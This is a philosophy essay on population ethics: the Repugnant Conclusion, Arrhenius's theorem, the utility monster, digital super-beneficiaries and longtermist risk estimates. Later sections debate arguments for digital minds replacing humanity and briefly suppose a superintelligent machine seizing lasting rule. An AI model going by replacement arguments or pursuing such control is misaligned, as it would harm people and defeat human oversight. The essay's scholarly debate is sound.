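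Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues for keeping the principle that, if two worlds contain the same people, one is better if it is better for some of them and worse for none. This requires limiting impartiality, perhaps to exchanges among finitely many people, which leaves many worlds without a clear ranking. For example, these principles alone don't rank a world where only the even-numbered people are happy against one where only the odd-numbered people are. Nebel's *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* reaches a worse conclusion for the single-scale view, which is that if rational people want only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals, they must care about some of them more than others.

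Some philosophers hope that better mathematics will help. In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, Schmied was persuaded by Toby Ord's proposal to use the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that get larger when you add 1. Curing a toothache can then raise an infinite total. But these sums generally depend on the order in which one counts the people, and a realist would have to say which order is correct.

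Carlsmith thinks that infinite ethics "punctures the dream of a simple, bullet-biting utilitarianism", though in *On infinite ethics* he adds that it is ultimately everyone's problem. It is a problem even for people who think the world is probably finite. If a choice has a one-in-a-million chance of producing infinite welfare, and no chance of producing infinite suffering, its expected total is infinite. So is the expected total of any other choice with some chance of infinite welfare and none of infinite suffering, however much the choices differ otherwise.

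## What trade-offs between lives does adding up value require?

If there are finitely many people and their welfare adds up, the sum settles every trade-off between their lives. A loss to some people leaves the world better whenever others gain more in total. This holds even if the others would not otherwise have existed, or are not human.

### Twenty trillion lives barely worth living

One possible future contains 10 billion people who live long, free and happy lives, with 100 units of welfare each. Another contains 20 trillion people whose lives have slightly more good in them than bad, with 0.1 units each. Total welfare is 1 trillion units in the first future and 2 trillion in the second, so on the single-scale view the second is better.

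Parfit called this result "the Repugnant Conclusion" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He stated it as the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Adding up value leads to this conclusion whatever the figures, because enough small amounts exceed any large one.

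Parfit also had an argument for the conclusion that doesn't assume that value is a sum.

| | Original people | Extra people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | none |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 | 10 billion at 30 |
| B | 10 billion at 67 | 10 billion at 67 |

A+ differs from A only in containing extra people, who have good lives and harm nobody, so it seems at least as good as A. B contains the same people as A+, but they are equally well off and their average welfare is higher, at 67 instead of 65. So B seems better than A+, and by transitivity it is better than A. *Was lockdown life worth living?* recounts that Parfit imagined B might have worse housing, overcrowded schools and more pollution, but that life there would still be well worth living. The same reasoning can be repeated starting from B, and each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by a third. After seventeen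 rounds, the argument implies that a population of about 1.3 quadrillion people with roughly 0.1 units of welfare each is better than A.

The problem therefore also arises for people who don't add up welfare. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* points out that it arises for every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal. But a realist who accepts incommensurability can respond, as a defender of the single scale cannot, that A+ and A are incommensurable. B can then be better than A+ without being better than A, just as a pay rise can improve a career in architecture without making it better than one in philosophy.

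Someone who wants to keep a single number can use average welfare instead of the total, which puts A first. But on this measure, adding a person in agony can be better than adding people with good lives. If ten people have 100 units each, adding one person in agony, at −50, lowers the average to about 86, while adding ten people at 60 lowers it to 80. Another option is to subtract a fixed amount, say 5 units, from each person's welfare before adding. The 20 trillion people then count for −98 trillion, which avoids the conclusion. But a hundred people at 4 units count for −100 and one person at −50 counts for −55, so adding the person in agony is again better.

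Twenty-nine philosophers and economists, including Zuber, Venkatesh, Broome, Greaves and Gustafsson, agreed in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021) that a theory can be adequate even if it entails the conclusion. They did not endorse the conclusion itself or total utilitarianism, and they had different reasons for agreeing. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion because people can't picture trillions of lives, and may be imagining lives that are actually bad, or imagining themselves as members of each population and preferring the one where they would be better off. Others think the conclusion may never matter in practice, since such a huge population may be impossible.

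Average utilitarianism also has similar results when past lives are included in the average. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, with welfare of −10 each, for a total of −1 trillion. Adding 10 billion people at 100 each raises the average to zero. Adding 20 trillion people at 0.1 each raises it to about 0.05, so average utilitarianism ranks the second addition higher.

The doubts about large numbers are reasonable, but the intuition also arises with smaller ones. Many people would prefer a thousand people at 100 to two million at 0.1, and two million is only the population of a large city. Parfit came to think he had relied too heavily on the intuition. In a 2017 paper, he called it a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

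### Arrhenius's circle

A person who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion may still balk at a worse one. Suppose the second future contains 30 trillion people at 0.1 and 10 billion people in torment, at −100. The total is 3 trillion minus 1 trillion, or 2 trillion, which is still more than the happy future's 1 trillion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls this the "Very Repugnant Conclusion". He proves that no ranking of populations can avoid results of this kind while meeting four other conditions that are hard to deny.

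His proof compares five populations in a cycle. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are the lowest levels at which life is worth living, and the numbers of people can be chosen so that every step holds.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | Many excellent lives and some terrible ones |
| Q | As many lives as P, some excellent and the rest at level 3 |
| R | A vast number of lives, all at level 3 |
| S | As many lives as R, all at levels 1 and 2 |
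| T | The excellent lives from P and a vast number at level 1 |

1. P is at least as good as Q. A slight gain for one person doesn't outweigh the loss of excellent lives by enough other people. By applying this repeatedly, Arrhenius shows that enough excellent lives can make up for the terrible ones in P.
2. Q is at least as good as R. Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding some terrible lives together with any number barely worth living. With the help of the condition in step 1, it follows that the excellent lives in Q are at least as good an addition as the extra lives at level 3 in R.
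3. R is better than S, because it has the same number of people, all equal, and each is better off than anyone in S.
4. S is at least as good as T. A slight loss to one well-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to the level that he drops to. Repeating this brings the excellent lives in T down to level 2, along with many lives that rise from level 1.
5. T is at least as good as P. There is some number of terrible lives such that adding them is no better than adding good lives, however many.

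Together, the steps imply that P is better than itself, which is impossible. So at least one of the five conditions is false, or "at least as good as" isn't transitive. Adding up welfare violates the condition in step 2. Averaging welfare violates the one in step 5, and so does subtracting a fixed amount from each person's score. Giving absolute priority to the worst off violates the one in step 1.

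The theorem doesn't assume that welfare can be measured in numbers or that every pair of populations can be compared, so giving up the single scale isn't enough to escape it. Giving up transitivity doesn't help much either, because Arrhenius has proved similar results about what people ought to choose, in which every available act is wrong.

The proof assumes that a series of slight differences can connect an excellent life with a terrible one. Thornley (2021), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, notes that critics have called this assumption dubious. If an excellent life is better than a barely good one by more than any number of slight steps, a ranking can meet all the conditions. But Thornley argues that the problem returns when people choose between gambles over populations, as they always do in practice. Knutsson disputes a different assumption, that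 one person's happiness can counterbalance another's misery. Someone who denies this assumption will reject step 1 and won't find the theorem paradoxical, but must also hold that no number of excellent lives could make up for one terrible life, which most people find hard to accept.

### Is this worse for realists?

Jeff McMahan has written that problems like these seem to him the greatest challenge to realism in ethics, greater than the usual arguments about whether objective values would be strange things. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, quotes him along with Shelly Kagan, who suggested that inconsistency would be easier to accept if morality were just a tool. The best tool for a purpose might be an inconsistent one, whereas a description of an independent reality can't be both inconsistent and true. (Neither Kagan nor Temkin, to whom he wrote this, gave up realism because of it.)

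Realists can simply reply that one of the five conditions is false, since they never claimed that every plausible moral belief is true. The more serious worry is that if careful people have thought hard about these conditions and at least one is still false, perhaps no moral intuition deserves trust. In the same way, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 contradicts 2 + 2 = 4 would shake people's confidence in all of arithmetic.

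Moberger answers with the example of a lottery in which exactly one of a trillion tickets wins. The trillion beliefs of the form "this ticket will lose" can't all be true, yet each is almost certain to be. So a set of beliefs can be inconsistent even though the method that produced them is very reliable. The example is less reassuring when applied to five conditions, since one false belief in five is a much higher error rate than one in a trillion. But Moberger also observes that one belief in an inconsistent set may be less compelling than the others, or rest on different grounds, so that rejecting it casts no doubt on the rest. This seems to fit the theorem, because a claim about adding any number of mediocre lives is much easier to doubt than the claim that a population is better if everyone in it is better off.

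Christopher Cowie draws a more radical conclusion in *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory*. Error theory holds that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true. Some philosophers think that certain moral principles are true because of the concepts in them, just as "bachelors are unmarried" is. Cowie argues that if Arrhenius's conditions have this status, and they can't all be true, then the moral concepts are defective. But it is doubtful that the conditions have this status, because total utilitarians reject the one in step 2 and nobody thinks they have misunderstood the word "better".

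Anti-realists also have to choose between populations. A person who ranks outcomes only by what she cares about can find all five conditions attractive, but she can't act on all of them. She can drop whichever she minds losing least, whereas a realist has to find out which is false and may get it wrong. The theorem is therefore a harder problem for realists, but it isn't evidence against their view. Zuber and colleagues likewise agreed that the Repugnant Conclusion gives no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.

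### Worse for whom?

Some people think the mistake was to compare populations without asking who gains and who loses. *Affecting future individuals* reports that the philosopher Rebecca Bennett asks whether anyone really cares about a harm that harms nobody. A person-affecting view turns this doubt into a principle. In one version, outcome X is worse than outcome Y only if it is worse for at least one person who exists in X. On this view, if a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, the world is no worse, because the child never exists to miss anything. If we add up welfare instead, a child with 60 units of welfare makes the world better even if her parents lose 50 between them.

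People usually want a reason to prefer the 10 billion excellent lives to the 20 trillion, but this view gives none if nobody exists in both futures. The larger future is then not worse for anyone in it, since their lives are worth living and they would not otherwise have lived. Zuber and colleagues mention this as one reason why entailing the conclusion need not count against a theory.

The main objection is Parfit's non-identity problem. In the earlier example of the clinic and the reservoir, Cleo would be born whichever the council built. In reality, a reservoir would affect who moved to the town, who met whom and when they had children. After a hundred years, different people would be alive. Suppose that Cleo will be born if the council builds the clinic, and Felix if it builds the reservoir.

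| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Felix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 4 | 4 | 9 | never born |
| Reservoir | 1 | 1 | never born | 16 |

The clinic is better for Ana and Ben and isn't worse for Cleo, who would otherwise never have lived, so by the person-affecting principle it is not the worse outcome. The same would be true if Felix stood to have 1,600 units, or if Ana and Ben were equally well off either way and the only question was whether the town's future inhabitant would have 9 units or 16. Most people think 16 would be better in that second case, and that a policy that ruined the lives of later generations would be bad even if different people would have been born without it. The principle is meant to protect individuals, but it gives almost no weight to people in the distant future.

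Defenders can try to repair the principle by comparing future people by their place in the population instead of their identity, so that Cleo and Felix count as the same person for this purpose. That gives the right verdict about the council, but the principle is then no longer about whether anyone is worse off. Others focus on what people are permitted to do. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* defines a rule that always permits not adding people if adding them would not benefit those who will exist anyway. The rule also forbids adding people if the only outcome that is best for those who will exist anyway has no additions. So if a couple would have 50 units each without a child, and 49 each with a child who has 80, the rule forbids them to have the child. Few people who dislike how strongly adding up value favours large families would accept that prohibition.

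### Separate persons

Trade-offs between people who already exist raise a different objection. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians take a principle that suits one person and apply it to a whole society. Ana may sensibly spend a painful hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because she gets the benefit as well as the pain. If Ben had to suffer the hour so that Ana could avoid the toothache, he would get nothing in return. Utilitarianism, Rawls wrote, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

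Scanlon imagines Jones, a technician at a television station, who is trapped in the transmitter room and getting painful electric shocks. His colleagues can either interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match to rescue him now or wait an hour until it ends. Suppose that waiting would lower Jones's welfare by 1,000 units and that an interruption would lower each viewer's by 0.001. If more than a million people are watching, total welfare will be higher if his colleagues wait. Scanlon thought that they should rescue him now however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's.

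Utilitarians reply that the outcome is better overall even though Jones is not one of the viewers, and they don't claim that the match compensates him. They say that any policy with winners and losers requires a judgement about what is better overall. A government that builds roads can expect some people to die on them, and it builds them so that millions of others can save a little time. Someone who had an equal chance of being Jones or any one of the viewers might accept the risk. But Jones and his colleagues already know that he is the one getting the shocks.

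Parfit offered utilitarians another reply. If he was right that personal identity comes in degrees, the boundaries between lives are less deep than Rawls supposed and may matter less. But Parfit saw that this could also count against adding up welfare within a life. If Ana's older self is only partly connected to her, making her suffer now for that older self is more like making Ben suffer for Ana.

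Richard Chappell argues that utilitarians needn't treat people as containers for welfare. Nobody regrets getting one banknote instead of another of the same value, but a utilitarian can care about Jones and each of the viewers separately, and regret what happens to Jones even if she thinks that leaving him is right. This is a good answer to the accusation that she doesn't value individuals. But it doesn't change what she does about the transmitter, and people who object to that still have reason to reject adding up value, or to deny that the better outcome settles what to do.

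Someone can reject adding up value across people and still accept that enough smaller claims sometimes outweigh one person's larger claim. Rawls's principle for social and economic inequalities favours the worst-off group. If it were applied to all choices, which he didn't intend, a tiny gain for the worst-off person would outweigh the ruin of everyone else. Most people who agree with Scanlon about Jones want a view between that rule and simple addition, on which two broken arms count for more than one but headaches never add up to a death. They then have to say where the adding stops along a series of gradually lesser harms, which is the same difficulty that led Rachels and Temkin to doubt transitivity.

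### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose that Ana and a monster must share 100 units of food. Ana's welfare is the square root of the amount she gets, and the monster's is ten times the square root of its amount. Their total welfare is highest when an extra crumb would add the same amount to either one's welfare. If Ana gets x and the monster gets y, then 1/(2√x) = 10/(2√y), so y = 100x.

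| | Ana's food | Monster's food | Ana's welfare | Monster's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 70.7 | 77.8 |
| Highest total | 1 | 99 | 1.0 | 99.5 | 100.5 |

Utilitarianism favours fairly equal shares only if people gain similar amounts from resources. Utilitarians often point out that money does more good for the poor than for the rich, but the monster also gains less and less from each extra unit of food, and maximising the sum still gives it 99 per cent. Ana would do better under the version of the priority view that adds up the square roots of each one's welfare. She would get about 18 units, but the monster would still get most of the food despite already being far better off.

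Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a utility monster, because its life would have to be millions of times better than other people's for it to gain more from the world's resources than billions of them would. But he thought the vast population of the Repugnant Conclusion was a second utility monster, and an easy one to imagine, because it needs only more lives and not a better kind of life. *Does clinical ethics need a Land Ethic?* also groups the two problems together, and traces both to adding up what is good for individuals. It proposes judging the state of a whole community over time instead, which resembles Moore's way of judging wholes. This would avoid adding up individual goods, but a community can remain stable while some of its members live very badly.

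In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that computers might one day run conscious minds, some of which could be "super-beneficiaries" that, like the monster, get far more welfare from the same resources than humans do. Such minds could think faster, cost less to maintain, copy themselves in minutes and perhaps feel more intense pleasures than any human. As an invented example, suppose the resources needed to support one person could run ten digital minds, each a hundred times as fast as a human mind. Together they would live through 1,000 years of experience in a single year. Even if their experience is only as good as the person's, adding up value favours giving them that person's resources.

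Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that such minds might make extremely good or extremely bad contributions to the future, and that some people dismiss the idea as too speculative. One doubt is whether these minds would have any welfare. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against treating every satisfied goal as happiness. A machine built to make paperclips meets its goal when it makes one, and a switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain" can be set to "pleasure", but few people would fill the universe with either. A defender of the sum can agree, because she counts only real welfare. The doubt gives her a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle what she should do if such minds turn out to be conscious and happy.

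Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend giving everything to super-beneficiaries. They compare three options: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. By the standard of total welfare, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. It could also be very good for humans, because a society with advanced digital minds might be so rich that even a tiny share of its wealth would exceed everything people have now. This makes the conflict much less severe in practice, though a strict maximiser still has to regard the human share as a small waste.

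### Replacing humanity

If some other beings could produce more welfare than humans from the same resources, a defender of adding up value seems committed to welcoming humanity's replacement by them. Suppose that humanity's future would contain 1,000 trillion units of welfare if it kept the resources within its reach, and that successors could use them to produce 10,000 trillion. Even if each of the 8 billion people now alive lost 100 units through the replacement, counting their grief at the end of humanity, those losses would take only 0.8 trillion off the total.

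She can point out that the figures are guesses and that nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. An attempt at replacement might produce a world with no welfare in it, or a great deal of suffering, and a future shared with such beings might be almost as good and much safer. These are reasons not to try, and they may be decisive for a long time. But if the figures were right and no shared future scored higher, she would have to say that replacement was the better outcome. If she also thinks that people must choose the best outcome, she would have to say that preventing it was wrong.

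Some people welcome the prospect of digital minds replacing humans. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for putting humans ahead of digital minds. The argument for replacement starts from impartiality. If pain matters equally whatever the colour of someone's skin, it is hard to see why it should matter less because the mind that feels it runs on silicon. The other premises are that these minds could live better lives than ours and that a world with better lives in it is better. Supporters can add that every generation gives way to another, and that few people regret that early apes had human descendants.

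In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that such ideas spread because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and people feel better if they can see humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the argument is mistaken. Evolution presumably explains why people favour their own kind, and that doesn't show that they are wrong to do so either.

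In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander tests the argument by imagining an invasion by aliens who are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. They plan to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. He also doubts that this is speciesism, since nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The example is a good objection to adding up value, which favours the aliens if they would gain more than humans lose. It is a weaker objection to replacement itself, because much of what is wrong with the invasion is the killing, and successors could take over peacefully if people chose to have fewer and fewer children.

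One objection that covers the peaceful case is that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. Mogensen cites G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick for this idea. Someone who loves an old cathedral, for example, wouldn't let a developer demolish it to build a slightly finer one. The objection still allows some change. Mogensen suggests that people who care most about the values that govern the future might count very different descendants as human, provided that the changes happened for the right reasons. A realist can accept all of this, but she has to give up the claim that value is a sum of welfare, since the cathedral matters apart from the welfare of its visitors.

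Other opponents say they prefer their own kind, much as they prefer their own families, and offer no theory of value. A mother wouldn't exchange her children for kinder and happier ones, and she doesn't think strangers are mistaken to love their own children more than hers. On this view, a preference for a human future needs no objective justification.

If there are no objective moral truths, this reply is hard to fault, because the successionist has only a preference to set against it. But if there are such truths, having a preference doesn't settle whether one may act on it. People also have an inherited urge to hurt their rivals, and most try to resist it. The mother's case is more persuasive because her love for her children seems to give her a real reason to keep them, not just an urge. Realists such as Scanlon, who stressed loyalty to one's friends, could accept this. It is less clear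 whether this kind of loyalty can extend to a whole species, most of whose members one will never meet. But a realist who thinks it can extend that far can oppose humanity's replacement, even if she agrees the successors would have better lives.

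## Does life before the singularity matter only as a means?

If far more minds could exist in the future than have existed so far, the people alive now may seem to matter mainly for what they make possible. Some writers expect such a future to follow a "singularity", when machines more capable than people drive very fast technological change. Forecasters disagree widely about whether and when anything like this will happen. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave roughly a 60 per cent chance that an AI system built with no human involvement would succeed an earlier one by the end of 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with a median date of 2050 if they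 do.

The thought that everything before the singularity matters "only as a means" could be any of three claims.

1. No final value: lives before the singularity have no value for their own sake.
2. Tiny share: those lives have final value, but they contain a tiny part of all the value there will ever be.
3. Rarely decisive: benefits to the people who live them almost never settle what anyone ought to do.

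Adding up welfare contradicts the claim that life before the singularity has no final value. Suppose Ana's life contains 4 units of welfare. Without it, the total would be 4 units lower, whether the rest of history contains 13 units or 13 trillion. Hewitt's pennies work the same way. Impartiality also means that dates make no difference. A toothache in 1348 was as bad as an equally painful one will be a billion years from now. So anyone who thinks that earlier people matter only as a means has given up the single-scale view.

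### How small is the share?

Roughly 100 billion (10¹¹) people have been born so far. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if civilisation spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has about 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. That gives 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time, or about 10³⁸ lives per century. His more cautious estimate counts only biological humans, with 10 billion around an average star. Even then, more than 10 trillion lives would begin every second, about a hundred times as many as in all of history so far.

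Those figures are rates. For totals, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) gives estimates for several possible futures, and *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) quotes a later estimate by Bostrom.

| Future | Future lives | Share of all lives that have already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 1,000 |
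| Solar System, biological | 10²⁷ | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Milky Way, biological | 10³⁶ | 1 in 10²⁵ |
| Milky Way, digital | 10⁴⁵ | 1 in 10³⁴ |
| Bostrom's 2013 figure for simulated lives | 10⁵² | 1 in 10⁴¹ |

If any of these futures comes about, and later lives are about as good as earlier ones, then the "tiny share" claim is true. When the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that all of history so far may come to seem "the merest prelude", he was, as Mogensen points out, describing humanity's potential and not making a prediction. Parfit likewise wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. If the future contains more suffering than happiness, the total for all of history could be negative, and it would make no sense to ask what share of it past happiness makes up. The digital figures also assume that digital minds would have welfare, which *Morally valuable post-human futures?* calls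 into question.

Counting animals increases the number of past lives. Tarsney and Thomas note that trillions of vertebrates have been alive at any time in the Earth's recent history. If a trillion had been born each year for the last 100 million years, the past would contain 10²⁰ lives. That is a million times the number of human lives in an Earthbound future, but still negligible beside 10³⁶.

Whether the past is a "tiny share" also depends on events that haven't happened yet. If humanity died out in 2100 after another 10 billion births, about nine-tenths of all human lives would already have begun by now, and they would not have been a prelude to a larger future.

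### From a tiny share to a decision

A life can be a tiny share of all value and still determine what someone ought to do. Suppose Ana can pull a child out of a pond, and 10³⁶ happy people will live later whatever she does. Their welfare is the same whether or not she saves the child, so the child's life determines what she ought to do. To conclude that present lives are "rarely decisive", a defender of summing value across lives has to show that people can now affect how many later lives there are or how well they go.

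In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He concluded that doing what is best for humanity's long-term course matters most.

Greaves and MacAskill explain that the expected number of future lives is so large because a small chance of a vast future can raise it far more than a substantial chance of extinction lowers it. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone who expected 10 billion lives per century for a million years comes to think there is a 1 per cent chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years, her expected number rises about a hundredfold. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. They also use 10¹⁸, and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴ for readers who give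 no credence to space settlement or digital minds.

They then look for actions people could take now that would have lasting effects. Most effects fade, but extinction would last, since humanity would almost certainly never evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent machine might also last, because the machine could copy itself indefinitely. In 2021 they compared spending $100 on reducing these risks with spending $100 on mosquito nets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000. The figures below are in lives saved, or the equivalent.

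| $100 spent on | If 10¹⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The figure of 100 for AI safety comes from assuming that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The spending would then lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. Multiplying that by 10¹⁴ lives gives a billion lives for $1 billion, or 100 for every $100.

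On the restricted estimate, only AI safety beats the nets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI safety figures. The asteroid figures are much better supported, but asteroid work beats the nets only if the future is far larger than 10¹⁴ lives. So the argument needs a speculative estimate of either the future's size or how much spending can affect it.

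A simpler comparison shows how much depends on the number of future lives. Suppose a government can either save 1,000 lives now or raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a billion. If survival would bring 10¹⁴ lives, the second option is worth 100,000 lives in expectation, and if it would bring 10²⁴, it is worth 10¹⁵. The two options are equally good if survival would bring a trillion lives, and above that number the second is better.

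Greaves and MacAskill claim only that far-future effects matter most in certain especially important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or what career a person chooses. They think this may also be true of many other decisions, but that it is far from obvious. They don't say that saving people from malaria does only a little good. It may even improve the far future, because healthy people build better institutions, though Greaves and MacAskill doubt that it is the best way to do so. Someone who chose mosquito nets for that reason would be treating the benefits to living people largely as a means, while still believing that those benefits have final value.

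The argument also gives little support to rushing towards a singularity. On Bostrom's figures, settling the supercluster one second earlier would add about 10²⁹ lives. But settlement could last for more than a billion years, so losing one percentage point of the chance that it ever happens costs as much as delaying it by more than 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should reduce the risk of catastrophe first and worry about speed afterwards. (He thought that someone with a person-affecting view had more reason to hurry, so that people now alive would live to see the benefits.)

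Discounting later welfare would stop the argument. At 1 per cent a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 10⁻⁴⁴ of a life today, so 10³⁶ such lives would count for less than one life today. But impartiality rules out discounting, so a defender of the single scale can't use it to soften her conclusions.

### Thorstad's century

Surviving this century is worth a great deal only if humanity is likely to survive later centuries too. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad uses this point to argue that pessimism about extinction risk weakens the case for putting more effort into preventing extinction. Many people who want that effort also think the risk is high. Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

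In his simplest model, each century humanity survives is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing has value after extinction.

1. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, of surviving two (1 − r)², and so on. The future is therefore worth v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v(1 − r)/r.
2. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this century and faces the same prospects again. So survival is worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.
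3. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it from r to (1 − f)r, which raises the chance of survival by fr.
4. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r has cancelled out. At a risk of 20 per cent, surviving this century is worth 5v, and halving the risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, for a gain of v/2, or half of one century's value. At 2 per cent, surviving is worth 50v, but halving the risk adds only 1 point, so the gain is again v/2. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than v, however small r is.

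The government's one-in-a-billion gain is a fixed amount rather than a fraction of the risk, so by the same reasoning it is worth v/r divided by a billion. If v is 10 billion lives, that is 10/r lives.

| Risk per century | Value of a one-in-a-billion gain |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 lives |
| 1% | 1,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 10,000 lives |

So a pessimist who thinks the risk will stay at 20 per cent should save the 1,000 people, but an optimist who puts it at 0.1 per cent should not.

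An obvious reply is that later centuries could be worth much more than this one. If civilisation spread in every direction at a steady speed, the space it occupied would grow with the cube of time, and its value might too. Thorstad calculates that a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would then be worth about 75 billion times v if the risk is 0.02 per cent per century. But if the risk is 20 per cent, the cut would be worth only about 60v, because humanity is unlikely to last long enough to benefit from the growth. Lasting reductions don't add much value when risk is high either. Cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 18 in every century for ever is worth five-ninths of v.

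The pessimist's best reply is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, so getting through this century may secure an enormous future. Thorstad traces this "time of perils" hypothesis to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent if the risk is 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
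|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces this danger only for a weekend and will probably have a long and happy life if she survives. She should spend a lot on staying alive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

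He finds the usual reasons for expecting the danger to end soon unconvincing. Humanity may grow wiser, but the risk would have to fall many times over, and familiar trends such as declining prejudice are unlikely to achieve that. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology causes most of the risk, and safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, technology that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Colonies on Mars would protect humanity from a volcano, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

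However, Thorstad sets aside the reason that matters most here, which is that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every other risk. If a singularity would do that, the years before it could be the weekend in his example. If machines more capable than people would instead keep producing new dangers, those years are more like a few days in the long year. So the step to "rarely decisive" depends on how safe the world would be after a singularity, as well as on how many minds it could hold.

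In another paper, summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad argues that leading models inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. Some improvements that sound small are possible only if long-run risk is very low. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would be worth far more than a billion lives. If that means adding 10⁻²⁰ to humanity's chance of lasting another billion years, the resulting chance must be at least 10⁻²⁰. Over 10 million centuries, that requires an average risk of no more than about 1 in 200,000 per century. Anyone who puts this century's risk at one in six and expects later centuries to be no safer can't believe that such an increase is possible.

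### Long shots

Even if the danger ends soon and the future is vast in expectation, people may still refuse to let very unlikely benefits decide what they do. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The long shot saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die for nothing. A theory that always prefers long shots when their payoffs are large enough is often called "fanatical".

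Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that fanaticism is hard to avoid. Their argument starts with the certainty of saving 1,000 people. Each step then lowers the chance of success by a thousandth of itself and multiplies the number of people saved by a million, which looks like an improvement. After about 28,000 steps, the chance of success is below one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final long shot is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Someone who accepts transitivity but rejects this conclusion has to say that, at some step, even an enormously larger benefit doesn't make up for a slightly smaller chance.

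This resembles the series of slightly milder pains that led Rachels and Temkin to doubt transitivity. A defender of the single scale can't give up transitivity, so she has to accept the long shot or find a bad step. If she also believes Bernoulli's hypothesis, on which gambles are as good as their expected welfare, she can't reject any of the steps.

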